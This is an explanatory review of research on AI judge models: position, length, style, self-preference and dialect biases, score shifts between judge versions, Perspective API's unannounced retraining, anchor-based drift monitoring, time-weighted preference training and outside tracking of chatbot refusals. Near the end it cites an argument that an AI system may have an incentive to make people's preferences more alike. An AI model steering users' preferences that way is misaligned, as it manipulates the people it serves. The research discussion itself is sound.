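Position bias is a tendency to prefer an answer because of where it appears. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judge models on pairs of answers, showing each pair in both orders. A judge without the bias would choose the first-placed answer half the time, so they measured each judge's distance from 50%. It ranged from 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B. Gemini 2.5 Flash was 12.5 points off, so a developer who switched to it from Gemini 2.5 Pro to save money would have got a much more biased judge. Newer models were not always less biased. The distance rose from 4.5 points for GPT-4o to 5.3 for GPT-4.1 and 8.3 for GPT-5.4.

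Asking a judge the same question several times does not reveal this bias. The two most biased judges were also highly consistent when they repeated a comparison. A good result on one task also does not guarantee a good result on another. Claude Haiku 4.5 was only 4.1 points off in that study, but *BayesJudge* (2026) found a strong bias when the same model compared summaries. It chose the same position in both orders in 795 cases, and in 794 of them it chose the second position.

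Norman and colleagues found almost no length bias (a preference for longer answers). For every judge, the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was below 0.011. But in ordinary answers, length is confounded with quality. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) isolated length by adding harmless filler. The bias they measured was 0.547 for the smallest judge they tested and about 0.13 for much stronger ones.

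Style bias is a preference for one way of presenting the same content over another. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), four of five judge models chose answers with markdown (headings, bullet points and bold type) over plain prose 73% to 97% of the time. The fifth, GPT-4o, chose markdown 53% of the time, and two people who looked at 30 of the answer pairs chose it 57% of the time on average. If a developer replaced GPT-4o with one of the other four judges, plain answers would lose more often even if readers' preferences stayed the same.

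To measure how far judges favour their own answers, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight recent models answer 620 questions from doctors and then rank all eight answers to each question, without knowing who had written them. A model might rank its own answer highly because the answer is good, so the researchers compared its ranking with the other judges' rankings of the same answer:

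self-preference = average rank from the other judges − rank from the answer's own model.

A judge's self-preference is how many places higher it ranks its own answer than the other judges do on average. If it ranks the answer third and the others' average is fifth, its self-preference is 2. All eight judges favoured their own answers, by 1.22 places on average. They did so without being told who had written each answer, and telling them reduced the effect by 0.09 places.

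Judges also prefer answers from related models. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) used four older families of open models, and no judge rated its own answers. The Qwen judge gave answers from other Qwen models 62.0% support, while the other three judges gave the same answers 54.4% on average, a difference of 7.6 points. Across the four families, this difference ranged from 3.4 to 8.4 points.

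Familiar wording may explain much of the family effect. Judges assigned about twice the probability per token to text from their own family, and controlling for predictability reduced the effect by 61%. This fits the first section's conjecture that a judge may mark down a word used in a sense new to it, although Awuni and colleagues did not test new senses.

### Wording associated with a social group

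Judge models may react to a writer's dialect, as the reward models tested by Mire and colleagues did. The closest evidence is Kondapally and colleagues' trait ratings of paired tweets. Those ratings don't measure answer quality, but a judge that rates a text as less intelligent might also give it a lower score.

When the models compared both versions of a tweet side by side, naming the dialects in the prompt widened the gap between African American English and mainstream English for two of the three models. Kondapally and colleagues also finetuned a Llama model to give both versions of a tweet the same ratings. The finetuning narrowed the gap for half the traits when the model rated tweets one at a time, but had inconsistent results when it compared them side by side. A developer who tests such a fix only on single texts could therefore overestimate how well it works for a judge that compares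 pairs.

A model's reaction to one dialect may not predict its reaction to another. The models in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* rated both African American English and Nigerian Pidgin below mainstream American English, but associated the two with different stereotypes. Neither study compared a judge with its successor, so we don't know how much these reactions change when a developer installs a new version.

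### Does a newer judge judge better?

Yang and colleagues compared judge models with human labels on four datasets. They followed two upgrade paths: four sizes of Qwen3, from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, and four successive releases from the Chinese company MiniMax. Only two of 18 comparisons between neighbouring models showed a significant improvement after correction for the number of tests, and both were between the two smallest Qwen models. Neighbouring MiniMax releases never differed by more than 2.2 percentage points in accuracy.

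Stronger judges were less sensitive to answer order, but it still affected them. The smallest Qwen model changed 32% of its verdicts when the answers swapped places, and the newest MiniMax model changed 14.7%. Taking several votes from the same judge helped little, because it tended to make the same mistakes each time. Five votes from the smallest Qwen model raised its accuracy on one dataset from 46.3% to 48.2%.

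Two versions of a judge can have similar accuracy and still give different verdicts. If each is right about 80% of pairs but they err on different pairs, they disagree about 40% of all pairs. A developer who compares only accuracy would see no change. To see that many individual answers had gained or lost, the developer would have to compare the two versions' scores text by text.

### Three judges and their successors

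Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, compared three pairs of open models: Qwen 3.5 and 3.6, Gemma 3 and 4, and Mistral Small 3.1 and 3.2. They downloaded fixed copies so the models could not change during the study. Both versions in a pair scored the same research proposals with the same prompt and settings.

The 348 proposals came from machine learning papers submitted to conferences between 2022 and 2026, with human reviewers' scores and lists of flaws. The researchers set aside 48 proposals (12 sound, 12 flawed and 24 ordinary) as an anchor set, a fixed collection of examples with stored human labels. The other 300 formed the pool, but the Qwen and Gemma pool figures below use only 220 of them.

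The researchers measured the average shift in standard deviations (SD), a unit based on how widely the scores are spread.

| | Qwen 3.5 → 3.6 | Gemma 3 → 4 | Mistral Small 3.1 → 3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average shift on the anchors | 0.31 SD more lenient | 0.30 SD stricter | 0.65 SD more lenient |
| Average shift on the pool | 0.33 SD more lenient | 0.11 SD stricter | 0.45 SD more lenient |
| Share of the top 30% that changed | 37% | 39% | 59% |
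| Pairs of proposals tied under the new version | 18% | 26% | 86% |

The result for Qwen is the clearest because the shift was almost the same size on both sets of proposals. Gemma's shift on the pool was not statistically distinguishable from zero, so the new version may not be stricter at all. The results contradict the common assumption that newer judges are harsher, but three pairs are too few to show what usually happens.

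The new Mistral gave 93% of the proposals in the pool the same score. Its written explanations were specific to each proposal, so it was still processing their content. When Zhang and Yang asked it to list flaws without giving a score, it listed more for the flawed proposals than for the sound ones, unlike its predecessor. The problem arose when the model turned its assessment into a number. Rewording the prompt without changing its meaning restored some of the variation in scores, and the same model scored computer code without bunching the scores together. The failure was therefore specific to this combination of model, prompt and task.

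The 59% figure for Mistral should be read with some caution. When almost every proposal has the same score, the top 30% depends mainly on how ties are broken, and even a random selection would replace only about 70% of the old top 30%. Other figures in the paper's appendices imply a turnover of about 34%. Even without a change of version, 38% of the old Mistral's top 30% changed when it scored the pool again. Zhang and Yang therefore compared the turnover between versions with the average turnover when each version repeated its own scoring. The change of version added about 12 percentage points for Qwen, 35 for Gemma and 14 for Mistral.

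### Moved origin, changed order and lost resolution

Zhang and Yang describe a judge with a simple formula:

score = g(w · z + b).

Here z stands for the judge's assessments of a text on several criteria, w is the weight of each criterion, and b is the judge's general leniency. The function g turns the total into the reported score. A new version of the judge can change b, w or g, and each change causes a different kind of failure.

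Suppose a judge scores four proposals on soundness and novelty, and the old version reports the plain average of the two scores. The last three columns show what a new version might do.

| Proposal | Soundness | Novelty | Old score | Moved origin | Changed order | Lost resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 4 | 6 | 7 | 4.8 | 6 |
| B | 4 | 6 | 5 | 6 | 5.6 | 6 |
| C | 3 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 4.6 | 6 |
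| D | 6 | 6 | 6 | 7 | 6.0 | 6 |
| Average | | | 5.25 | 6.25 | 5.25 | 6 |

If the origin has moved, the new judge adds one point to every score. If the developer accepts proposals that score at least 6, they will now accept B as well as A and D. Raising the threshold to 7 restores the old decisions, so this failure is easy to fix.

In the case where the ranking changes, the new judge gives novelty a weight of 0.8 and soundness 0.2. B overtakes A, although the average score stays at 5.25. No formula can convert the old scores into new ones, because A and D had the same score under the old judge and have different scores under the new one. The developer has to score the old texts again with the new judge or keep using the old judge.

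If the new judge has lost resolution, it gives a 6 for every total between 4 and 6. Its average makes it look slightly more lenient, but its scores no longer show which proposal is better. The developer should not use this judge for the task unless another prompt restores the differences between scores.

Real judges fit these categories only roughly. Zhang and Yang classify Qwen mainly as a moved origin, Gemma as a changed order and Mistral as lost resolution. For Qwen, a conversion fitted to 40 or more randomly chosen proposals typically removed about three quarters or more of the average gap. But even a conversion fitted to the whole pool explained less than 8% of the gap's variation across proposals. Much of that variation was probably noise, since the gaps for individual proposals did not reproduce well.

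Gemma's gaps were much more reproducible. The new version was 0.80 SD stricter on the proposals that human reviewers had rated lowest and 0.43 SD more lenient on those they had rated highest, and these changes nearly cancelled out in the average. A judge could produce the same pattern by using more of the scale, without changing the order of the proposals, so the extra turnover in Gemma's top 30% is better evidence of reordering.

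A changed ranking can also be an improvement. Of the six judges, Gemma 4 agreed most with the human reviewers about soundness, with a rank correlation of 0.59, compared with 0.29 to 0.35 for the others. Going back to Gemma 3 just to keep the scores comparable would be a mistake if the aim is to find sound proposals. But combining Gemma 3's old scores and Gemma 4's new ones in a single ranking would mix two standards.

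### Why the same facts did not close the gap

The new version of a judge might score differently because it has more knowledge of the subject. In that case, giving both versions the same information should bring their scores closer together. Zhang and Yang had a third model extract about six plain facts from each proposal, such as the method and the planned datasets, and gave these facts to both versions of Qwen and Gemma.

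The facts narrowed the gap by only 0.06 SD, which was not significantly different from zero. The researchers also tried a placebo, a list of general facts about the field with no information about the particular proposal. It narrowed the gap by 0.17 SD for Qwen and 0.11 SD for Gemma, more than the real facts did. The small effect of the real facts therefore probably came from adding any list to the prompt.

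The formula suggests that facts might not help because two versions that agree about a proposal's method and datasets can still weight soundness differently or convert the same assessment into a different score. They may also identify different flaws. Another model compared the written explanations for proposals whose scores had changed by at least a point. It found essentially the same assessment behind both scores in 46% of cases for Qwen, but only 19% for Gemma and 16% for Mistral. In most of the other cases, the two versions had named different flaws.

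This test rules out less than it might seem to, because the facts covered only about 5% of the flaws that human reviewers had identified. The researchers had deliberately kept evaluation out of those facts. Lists of actual flaws covered about 29% and seemed to narrow the gap for Qwen, but the effect did not reappear in a planned repeat with Mistral. Nobody has yet tested a full set of evidence written by experts.

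Web search, suggested earlier for judges that misunderstand slang, would have the same limit. If both versions interpret a word correctly but one penalises it more, providing a definition would probably have little effect on their scores.

### An audit before the switch

Zhang and Yang propose a test that a developer can run before relying on a new judge. Both versions score the anchor set more than once. With 48 anchors and two rounds, this takes 192 calls. The developer then asks, in this order:

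1. Does one score make up more than half of the new judge's scores, or does the judge barely separate sound texts from flawed ones (by less than 0.30 SD)? If so, resolution is lost and the developer should not use the judge.
2. Do the two versions' rankings agree less with each other than each version agrees with itself on a repeat? If so, the order has changed, and the developer should rescore the old texts or keep the old judge.
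3. Do the versions disagree about more than 10% of accept-or-reject decisions? If so, and the order is intact, the developer can use the anchors to convert the scores.

The anchors must include both sound and flawed texts. In one experiment, 62% of random selections of eight anchors made the separation impossible to calculate. About 24 well-chosen anchors were enough for judges that still worked. The test is run once, before a switch, whereas *Who Drifted* (2026) uses anchors for continuous monitoring.

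Because Zhang and Yang settled the thresholds after seeing much of their data, they tried them on two new pairs of judges. GPT-5.5 was 0.45 SD stricter than GPT-5.4 on the anchors, and DeepSeek's larger V4 model was 0.42 SD more lenient than its smaller one. Neither had lost resolution, and the audit recommended converting the scores in both cases. The researchers also scored the 220 pool proposals with the GPT pair. The two versions disagreed on 33% of the decisions, far more than the 12.5% on the anchors, so the audit had underestimated the problem. A conversion based on the anchors reduced the disagreement to 19%.

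The audit is more convincing as a test for lost resolution than for telling a moved origin from a changed order. The trials on new judges used thresholds only for separation and for accept-or-reject decisions, not for rankings. Taken literally, the ranking test would have flagged the GPT pair too, because the two versions' rankings correlated at 0.85 with each other, below the 0.89 and 0.92 that each version reached with itself. The test also flags Qwen, the main example of a moved origin. It would be more useful if it required a minimum drop in agreement, since almost any new version will reorder a few texts.

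### What research proposals can show about slang

Zhang and Yang scored research proposals and, in a smaller study, computer code. They found that judges change between versions, but they did not show that slang, or any change in what words suggest, caused the difference. One small experiment gives some evidence against wording as the cause, at least for Gemma. The researchers had a model remove hedging and rhetorical emphasis from the 24 proposals with the most unusual gaps, and the size of the gaps hardly changed. But hedging in a research proposal is very different from slang such as "let him cook", so the experiment provides little evidence about informal language.

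Having both judges score the paired slang and plain texts described earlier could show whether the new judge reacts differently to a word. Suppose the old judge gives the plain version 7 and the slang version 6.5, while the new judge gives them 8 and 6.5. The slang version's score is the same, but its disadvantage has grown from 0.5 points to 1.5, which someone tracking only the slang texts would miss.

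### Perspective API, a scorer that changed without notice

Perspective API, Google's toxicity scorer, has an earlier and longer record of the same problem. Researchers used it much like a judge model, although it is a classifier trained for one purpose rather than a language model that follows a judging prompt. It scores a text from 0 to 1 for how likely readers are to find it toxic, meaning rude or unreasonable enough to drive people out of a discussion. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau et al., 2026) reviewed 241 research papers, of which 61 used the API to evaluate language models and 29 used it to filter their training data.

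Jigsaw, the Google unit that runs the service, retrained the model from time to time. Hartmann and colleagues agree that it needed updates, because slurs and coded insults change. But Jigsaw did not label the versions or let users choose an older one, and it announced only some of the changes. A researcher who saw scores fall could not tell whether people were writing differently or the model had changed.

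In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) measured the effect by rescoring RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of about 100,000 text openings from the web that researchers use to test whether language models produce toxic continuations. Perspective labelled 11,676 of the openings toxic in February 2023, down from 21,744 in the published scores, which dated from 2020 or earlier. Pozzobon and colleagues describe this as a 49% reduction, although these counts give 46%. About 10,000 openings had changed from toxic to non-toxic, and only 232 in the other direction.

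The largest individual changes look more like corrected mistakes than changes in connotation. The score for a sentence about the Indonesian football club Semen Padang fell from 0.87 to 0.01, and the score for one that began by describing arthropods as invertebrates fell from 0.84 to 0.11. The score for a sentence containing "bullshitters" rose from 0.10 to 0.78, presumably because the newer model detects more forms of swearing. Many of the openings that lost their toxic label contained "black", "white" or "sex". Jigsaw's early tests had found that the tool scored harmless sentences as toxic just for naming an identity, so some of these changes may also be corrections. But such words are probably common in the collection, so counting them does not show what the retraining changed.

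The new scores also altered comparisons between language models. Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the stored outputs of 37 models in HELM, a public benchmark that was then about six months old. The values of 13 models changed on its main toxicity measure, which moved 24 models in the ranking. OpenAI's text-curie-001 rose from 35th place to 23rd, where first place means least toxic, although its outputs were the same. HELM had been adding new models over time without rescoring the old ones, so the older models' scores came from a harsher version of the scorer.

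The scores fell by different amounts, so subtracting a constant would not have solved this. One method of making models less toxic, published only months earlier, saw a measure of its worst outputs fall from 33.2% to 23.6%, yet it now looked worse relative to its competitors. In Zhang and Yang's terms, both the origin and the order had changed. The remedy was to score all the stored outputs again with the same version.

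That remedy will soon be unavailable. According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, Perspective API will remain active until 31 December 2026, and Jigsaw will not help users move to another tool. Hartmann and colleagues have published its scores for 5.9 million pieces of text from 77 datasets. After the closure, researchers can still study those scores, but they cannot score new text on the same scale or check an old result by running it again.

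## Methods for detecting and following drift

A falling score can mean that the product has become worse, that the judge model has changed, or that people have begun to read the words differently. Rescoring stored texts can show whether the judge has changed, but only new human labels can show whether people now read the words differently. Most of the experiments below simulated drift. The few that followed real people or systems lasted between two weeks and a few months, while most connotations change over years.

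### A changed judge or a worse product?

Suppose a company has a judge model score its chatbot's answers, and the average drops. Yitao Li's *Who Drifted* describes a way to tell whether the chatbot has got worse or the judge's provider has updated the judge without notice. Before monitoring starts, the company sets aside a fixed set of answers with human labels, called anchors. After every five ordinary answers, the current judge rescores one anchor chosen at random. Changes to the chatbot can't affect the anchors, so if the judge's scores on them move relative to the stored labels, the judge has changed.

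For each rescored anchor, the gap between judge and human is

g = (y − h + 1) / 2,

where y is the judge's score and h the human label, both between 0 and 1. Exact agreement gives 0.5, and a harsher judge gives a lower number. Since judges rarely match people exactly even at the start, the company compares g with a baseline q, the original judge's average gap over all the anchors.

The evidence accumulates by multiplication. To test whether the judge has become harsher, the company starts with an evidence score of 1 and, after each anchor, multiplies it by

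1 + λ × (q − g).

The number λ sets how much one anchor counts, and the company may use only earlier anchors to choose it. A second score with the sign reversed tests for leniency. With q at 0.55 and λ at 1, if an update lowers every gap to 0.50, each anchor multiplies the score by 1.05. The score then passes 100 after 95 anchors, or 475 ordinary answers.

If the judge has not changed, the gaps average q and the multiplier averages 1. By Ville's inequality, a standard result in probability, the chance that such a score ever reaches 100 is then at most 1 in 100, however often someone checks it. The alarm threshold is

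2R / α,

where R is the number of qualities the judge scores and α is the accepted risk of a false alarm. With five qualities and a risk of 10%, the threshold is 100. There are ten evidence scores (five qualities in two directions), each with at most a 1% chance of a false alarm.

A similar process watches the ordinary answers for a drop in quality. The verdict depends on which alarm goes off and when:

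- If neither goes off, the verdict is no drift.
- If the anchor alarm goes off before the product alarm, or at most W answers after it, the verdict is a changed judge.
- If the product alarm goes off and the anchor alarm does not follow within W answers, the verdict is a worse product.

The waiting period W is necessary because a harsher judge also lowers the scores of ordinary answers, which can set off the product alarm first.

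Li tested the method on 1,498 assistant answers with human ratings, in simulated streams of 1,200 answers where the judge changed after the 300th. When Gemini 3.5 Flash replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge, the average score for each quality moved by no more than about 0.07. With 200 anchors, the method detected the change in 60 of 60 runs, typically after about 500 answers. With 50 anchors, rescored a quarter as often, it detected the change in only 4 of 60. In a harder test, the same judge received a stricter grading prompt. With W set to 300, the method attributed the change to the judge in 110 of 120 runs and wrongly attributed it to the product in the other 10.

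All 60 runs used the same version change and drew on the same answers, so they are weak evidence of how the method would handle other updates. On a second dataset, which contained summaries, the method detected the version change in 50 of 60 runs and correctly attributed the prompt change to the judge in all 120. In half of the prompt-change runs, the product had also got worse. "Judge" still counted as the correct verdict in those runs, because nobody can trust product scores from a judge that has changed. The company would have to look for the fault in the product separately.

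The usual alternative is to run a z-test on the recent gaps after every new anchor and raise an alarm if the result is significant at the 5% level. In streams where nothing changed, this gave a false alarm 75% of the time, because each repeated test is another chance for a false alarm. The accumulating score gave a false alarm in 2 of 60 such streams.

Monitoring cost about 64% as much as having the strong judge score every answer, or 68% to 71% with the longer waiting period. At Li's prices, that is $1.00 to $1.11 per thousand answers instead of $1.56. Monitoring costs less because a cheap judge scores every answer and the strong judge scores only a sample and the anchors. A setting that cost 21% as much as full scoring by the strong judge missed most real drops in quality. These figures exclude the cost of the human labels.

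### What stored labels cannot show

If "bop" turned from a compliment into an insult while the judge stayed the same, neither the stored labels nor the judge's scores would change, and no alarm would go off. Li acknowledges the problem and recommends relabelling the anchors from time to time. An updated judge that had correctly learned the new sense could also set off the alarm, because its scores would move away from the old labels. The judge would have changed, but going back to the old version would be the wrong response.

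The method could also miss a real change in how a judge scores slang, because it pools all the anchors. If 5% of them contain slang and the new judge scores those 0.3 lower, the average score falls by only 0.015, much less than most of the shifts in the tests. A developer who cares about slang would need a separate anchor set for it.

### Relabelling 200 answers

Suppose a developer has 200 answers containing slang that raters labelled acceptable or unacceptable in 2024, along with labels for 200 plain versions with the same meaning. In 2026, a matched pool of raters labels all of them again under the same instructions, and so does the current judge model. With only two possible labels, at least two of the three sources must agree on each answer, which leaves four patterns. The counts are invented:

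| Pattern | Likely meaning | Slang answers | Plain versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three agree | no sign of change | 130 | 164 |
| Old and new labels agree, judge differs | the judge is wrong | 14 | 12 |
| Old labels and judge agree, new labels differ | people's reading has changed and the judge has not followed | 40 | 12 |
| New labels and judge agree, old labels differ | people's reading has changed and the judge reflects it, or the old label was a mistake | 16 | 12 |

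Human labels changed for 56 of the slang answers but also for 24 of the plain versions, where drift is an unlikely explanation. The difference of 32 is therefore a better estimate than 56 of how many changes are due to slang. Nearly all of that difference is in the third row, so the judge appears to be out of date. The judge's errors in the second row are about as common for plain versions as for slang. The developer would need the judge's scores from 2024 to know whether those errors are new.

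The developer should also count the changes for each expression. Suppose the 200 answers cover 20 expressions, with ten answers each. Drift is a much better explanation if nine of the ten "bop" answers went from acceptable to unacceptable than if nine changes were scattered over nine expressions.

Raters can change their labels over periods too short for language to have changed. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, and repeated six of the comparisons within and across sessions over up to two weeks. The 404 people who completed at least three sessions changed their answers to identical comparisons about 6% to 20% of the time on average, and more often when the choice was difficult. Choosing who gets a kidney is very different from labelling slang, so these rates are only a rough guide.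 But if a developer had 200 answers relabelled by one rater each and 12% of the labels changed, that would not be good evidence of drift.

The best way to match raters depends on whether the developer wants to know how individuals have changed or how today's users react. If the developer brings back the same people, a changed label shows that someone changed their mind, but everyone is two years older and the youngest users are missing. Recruiting the same age mix fills that gap, but the youngest group then consists largely of new people. *Modeling subjectivity (by Mimicking Annotator Annotation) in toxic comment identification* (2023) compares labels for online comments from 2017, 2022 and 2023, but different annotators supplied each set, and those in 2023 were experts. A difference between the years could therefore come from the annotators as easily as from the passage of time.

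### Fresh labels every week

Netflix collects new human labels regularly. It uses judge models to check short explanations of why it recommends a film or series, and Kong, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations*, describe how it monitors them. Each week, at least three raters label each of about 300 explanations, and the majority label counts as correct. The company then measures how well the judge and each rater match the majority. An alert goes off unless

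judge's result ≥ raters' average − 2 × raters' standard deviation.

If three raters correctly reject 94%, 90% and 86% of the bad explanations, their average is 90% and their standard deviation is 4 points, so the judge must reject at least 82%, which is two standard deviations below the average. This rule allows for weeks when the explanations are hard to judge, but that could be a weakness when connotations drift. When a word starts to divide raters, their results spread out. Results of 90%, 80% and 70% would lower the bar to 60%, just when the judge needed closer attention. Three raters are also too few for a reliable standard deviation.

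The judge passed every week of a five-week test on tens of millions of users, so the alert never triggered retuning. Reviewers still noticed recurring problems that did not show up in the agreement figures, such as explanations that met every requirement but read oddly. When a problem recurs, Netflix's writing experts revise the guidelines that both the raters and the judge use. Kong and colleagues caution that their experiments lasted months, so they cannot say how the system would handle changes over years.

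Weekly labels show whether the judge agrees with people now. The explanations are new each week, so a growing disagreement could come from new films as well as new attitudes. Relabelling old texts is the better way to separate the two. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) gives another reason to ask people more than once: some consequences of an answer become clear only after the user has acted on it.

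### Giving older preferences less weight

Once a developer knows that preferences have changed, throwing away every old label would be expensive. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, propose non-stationary direct preference optimisation, which keeps the old labels but reduces their influence. It modifies direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common way to train an assistant directly on preference pairs. For a prompt x with preferred answer a and rejected answer b, let

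d = τ × log[π(a|x) / π_ref(a|x)] − τ × log[π(b|x) / π_ref(b|x)].

Here π is the model in training, π_ref is the fixed reference model it started from, and τ is 1/β in the notation of the first section. Training minimises

loss = −Σ γ^(T − t − 1) × log[1 / (1 + exp(−d))],

where the sum runs over all pairs, t is the time step when a rater labelled the pair, and T is the present. The fraction inside the logarithm is the Bradley-Terry probability that a beats b. With γ = 1, every label counts equally and the formula is ordinary DPO. With γ = 0.95, the newest labels have a weight of 1, labels about 14 steps older have half that, and labels 99 steps older have 0.6%.

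Suppose raters chose wording A 60% of the time in the first 80 of 100 equally large batches, and 40% of the time in the last 20. Ordinary training weights all batches equally, so the overall preference for A would be 56% and training would make A more common. With γ = 0.95, each batch counts 0.95 times as much as the one after it. The weighted preference is then about 47%, so training would make A slightly less common.

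Son and colleagues tested the method on Llama 2 7B with simulated drift over 100 time steps. They measured how often the trained model ranked the currently preferred answer higher on prompts it had not seen.

- **Opinions of different countries.** The labels started with survey answers from the United States and gradually moved to those of Germany, Japan or Brazil. The weighted method was right more than 60% of the time, while ordinary DPO was right about 55% of the time.
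- **A switch of reward model.** One reward model supplied the labels up to a certain step and a different one afterwards. The weighted method's advantage reached about 20 points when the switch came late and reversed most of the labels. When it reversed 70% or fewer, the two methods did about equally well.
- **From helpfulness to safety.** The labels gradually moved from rewarding helpful answers to rewarding safe ones, and the weighted method was ahead by more than 10 points.

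Without drift, the weighted method did as well as ordinary DPO. A simpler remedy, adding the time step to the prompt, made little difference in the test with countries. In a small artificial problem, using only recent labels worked about as well as weighting, but training took longer and the result depended more on how many time steps of labels the developer kept.

These tests favour the method somewhat. Every simulated change ended in a clear new preference, and for the country test the researchers selected answers on which the two countries differed by at least 20 percentage points. In the helpfulness and safety tests with a sudden switch, they calculated γ from the date of the switch, which a real developer would not know. A rough guess at γ may be good enough, since results in the artificial problem were similar for values between 0.5 and 0.97. None of the experiments included people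 changing their minds or words changing connotation.

Drift also slows learning in theory. For a simplified model, Son and colleagues prove an error bound that shrinks with the fourth root of the number of labels, whereas standard bounds for fixed preferences shrink with the square root. Halving the bound therefore takes 16 times as many labels instead of four times as many.

### Old labels that are still right

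The weighting depends only on a label's age. A rater who rejected an answer in 2022 because it contained a false medical claim would still be right today, but that label loses weight as fast as one about slang. With γ = 0.95, labels from 100 equal steps carry about as much total weight as 20 steps would without discounting. The loss is worst for rare subjects. If a developer collected labels about a danger only once, near the beginning, those labels would now count for almost nothing.

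Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy (2026), in *PEARL*, address this problem in a system that chooses among finished answers for each user. They point out that someone who used to want concise answers and now wants detailed ones still wants accurate ones. Their system predicts how the user will rate each answer, shows one and learns from the rating. If the prediction misses by more than that user's recent average, the system lowers its confidence about the combination of features involved but not about the others. In tests on the PRISM data with simulated drift, it did 3 to 10 points better than methods that forget everything at the same rate. The system learns by updating a small reward model shared by all users, while the language models that write the answers stay unchanged. The tests therefore do not show how selective forgetting would affect an assistant trained on such a reward model's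 scores.

*ATLAS* (2026) periodically replaces the reference model π_ref. Its theory, which it describes as deliberately stylised, suggests that a fixed reference model can build up bias as preferences drift. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) has a model infer current preferences from examples in the prompt, so developers don't have to retrain a reward model after every change. It also uses people's response times, because a choice alone does not show how strong a preference is.

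Reweighting preference labels may have little effect on a model's stated values. *Value Drifts* (2025) trained models on two popular preference datasets and found that this hardly changed the stances on contested topics that the models had learned from earlier fine-tuning on example answers. A developer who wanted to change those stances might also have to replace the example answers.

For drift in words, a more targeted approach would be to collect new labels only for pairs in which just one answer contains an expression that has drifted, and keep all other old labels at full weight. If "bop" had drifted and "accurate" had not, labels about accuracy would keep all their influence. Nobody appears to have tested this, and it would miss drift in any expression the developer had not thought to relabel.

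### Testing public models from outside

Outsiders can repeat the same questions and record when a public model's answers change. Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) did this in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, using 3,121 Wikipedia pages on 421 topics. Most topics came from the Pew Research Center's list of research subjects, and 20 were heavily censored on the Chinese web. Every two weeks in the summer of 2025, the researchers asked GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and DeepSeek's chatbot to repeat each page and counted refusals. They gave DeepSeek the pages in English and Chinese. They also ran the pages weekly through OpenAI's moderation tool. They always used the same version of each page, so edits to the pages could not have caused a change in refusals.

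Overall refusal rates were low, from 1.2% for GPT-5 to 3.9% for GPT-4.1, but rates on some topics changed sharply. Between 18 August and 1 September, GPT-4.1's refusals on Israel's global image rose from 20% to 60%, while GPT-5 and the moderation tool showed no such increase. In early September, GPT-5's refusals on abortion rose from none to 20%. OpenAI had not announced either change. The changes are large partly because each topic had at most ten pages. The rise for abortion came from two pages, "History of abortion" and "Medical abortion".

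Chance could produce changes of this size, so Dai and colleagues ran several pages through GPT-4.1 another 100 times each. The model always refused "History of abortion" and never refused "Skilled worker", a control. It refused "Anti-abortion movements" 75 times, although it had repeated that page in the regular tests, so one request may not reveal that the model usually refuses a page. Dai and colleagues conclude that refusals about abortion probably did increase, but the reruns mainly show how the model behaved after September because there were no 100 repetitions from before then to compare them with.

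The record also does not show why the model changed. Texas legislators passed a bill on abortion medication that same week, but the timing alone does not show that OpenAI was responding to it. Like an anchor set, the record shows that a model changed but not whether its users did.

The same design would work for slang. Researchers could ask a model every month to explain or rate a fixed set of sentences, repeating each request many times. They would need to keep the raw answers as well as the counts. Dai and colleagues identified refusals by searching for set phrases and needed almost entirely new ones for GPT-5, so they could have mistaken a change in how the model worded its refusals for a change in what it refused.

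### Who can monitor what, and at what cost

| Question | Who can check | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| Has a judge model changed? | anyone who uses it and has labelled anchors | about $1 per thousand answers, plus the labels |
| Do people read a word differently? | anyone with dated labels and records of who gave them | about $200 in wages for one round |
| Has a public chatbot changed? | anyone | $11,000 to $14,000 a year for weekly tests of three models on 3,121 pages |

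The $200 would cover five raters for each of the 200 slang answers and 200 plain versions, at half a minute per judgement and the $12 an hour that Keswani and colleagues paid. Recruitment fees and matching the raters would add to the cost. Missing records are probably a bigger obstacle than money, because few organisations have old labels with dates and enough information about the raters to recruit a similar pool. Outsiders could start with DICES, which records both, although its conversations may contain little slang.

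The cost of outside testing depends mostly on the length of the texts. Dai and colleagues paid up to $210 to run all their pages through GPT-5 once, and they estimate that repeating the runs enough to measure chance variation could cost 100 times as much. Two hundred answers of about 300 tokens each contain roughly 1/300 as much text, so 100 repetitions would cost about $70 at the same prices.

Before switching judges, a developer can also run the 192-call audit described earlier. Rewards are harder for outsiders to check. Anyone can compare an open reward model's scores for text with and without a word, or count how often a model uses the word before and after training if both versions are public. For most commercial assistants, only the developer can do either.

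### Should a model follow changing usage?

Current usage may be a poor guide. A new sense may disappear within a year, or an organised group may be promoting it. Weighting recent labels more heavily makes a model more vulnerable to both problems. With γ = 0.95, the last five of 100 equal batches carry about 23% of the total weight, compared with 5% in ordinary training. A campaign that influenced raters only during those five batches would therefore have more than four times the effect.

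The model itself may also have caused the change. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, argue that AI systems help form the preferences that developers then try to satisfy. They distinguish immediate wants from practical goals, identity and lasting values, and want developers to protect people's long-term values from manipulation. Klassen, Alamdari and McIlraith (2024), in *Pluralistic Alignment Over Time*, note that a less varied set of preferences may be easier to satisfy, which could give an AI system an incentive to make people's preferences more alike. In a milder case, if readers came to dislike "delve" because ChatGPT overused it, new labels would record a reaction that ChatGPT had produced.

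A model can learn how people use a word without adopting their attitude. For example, a moderation system can protect people from being insulted as a "bop" only if it has learned that the word can be an insult. Not updating a model is also a choice, because a model trained on labels from 2024 continues to apply the preferences of the people who rated answers that year.

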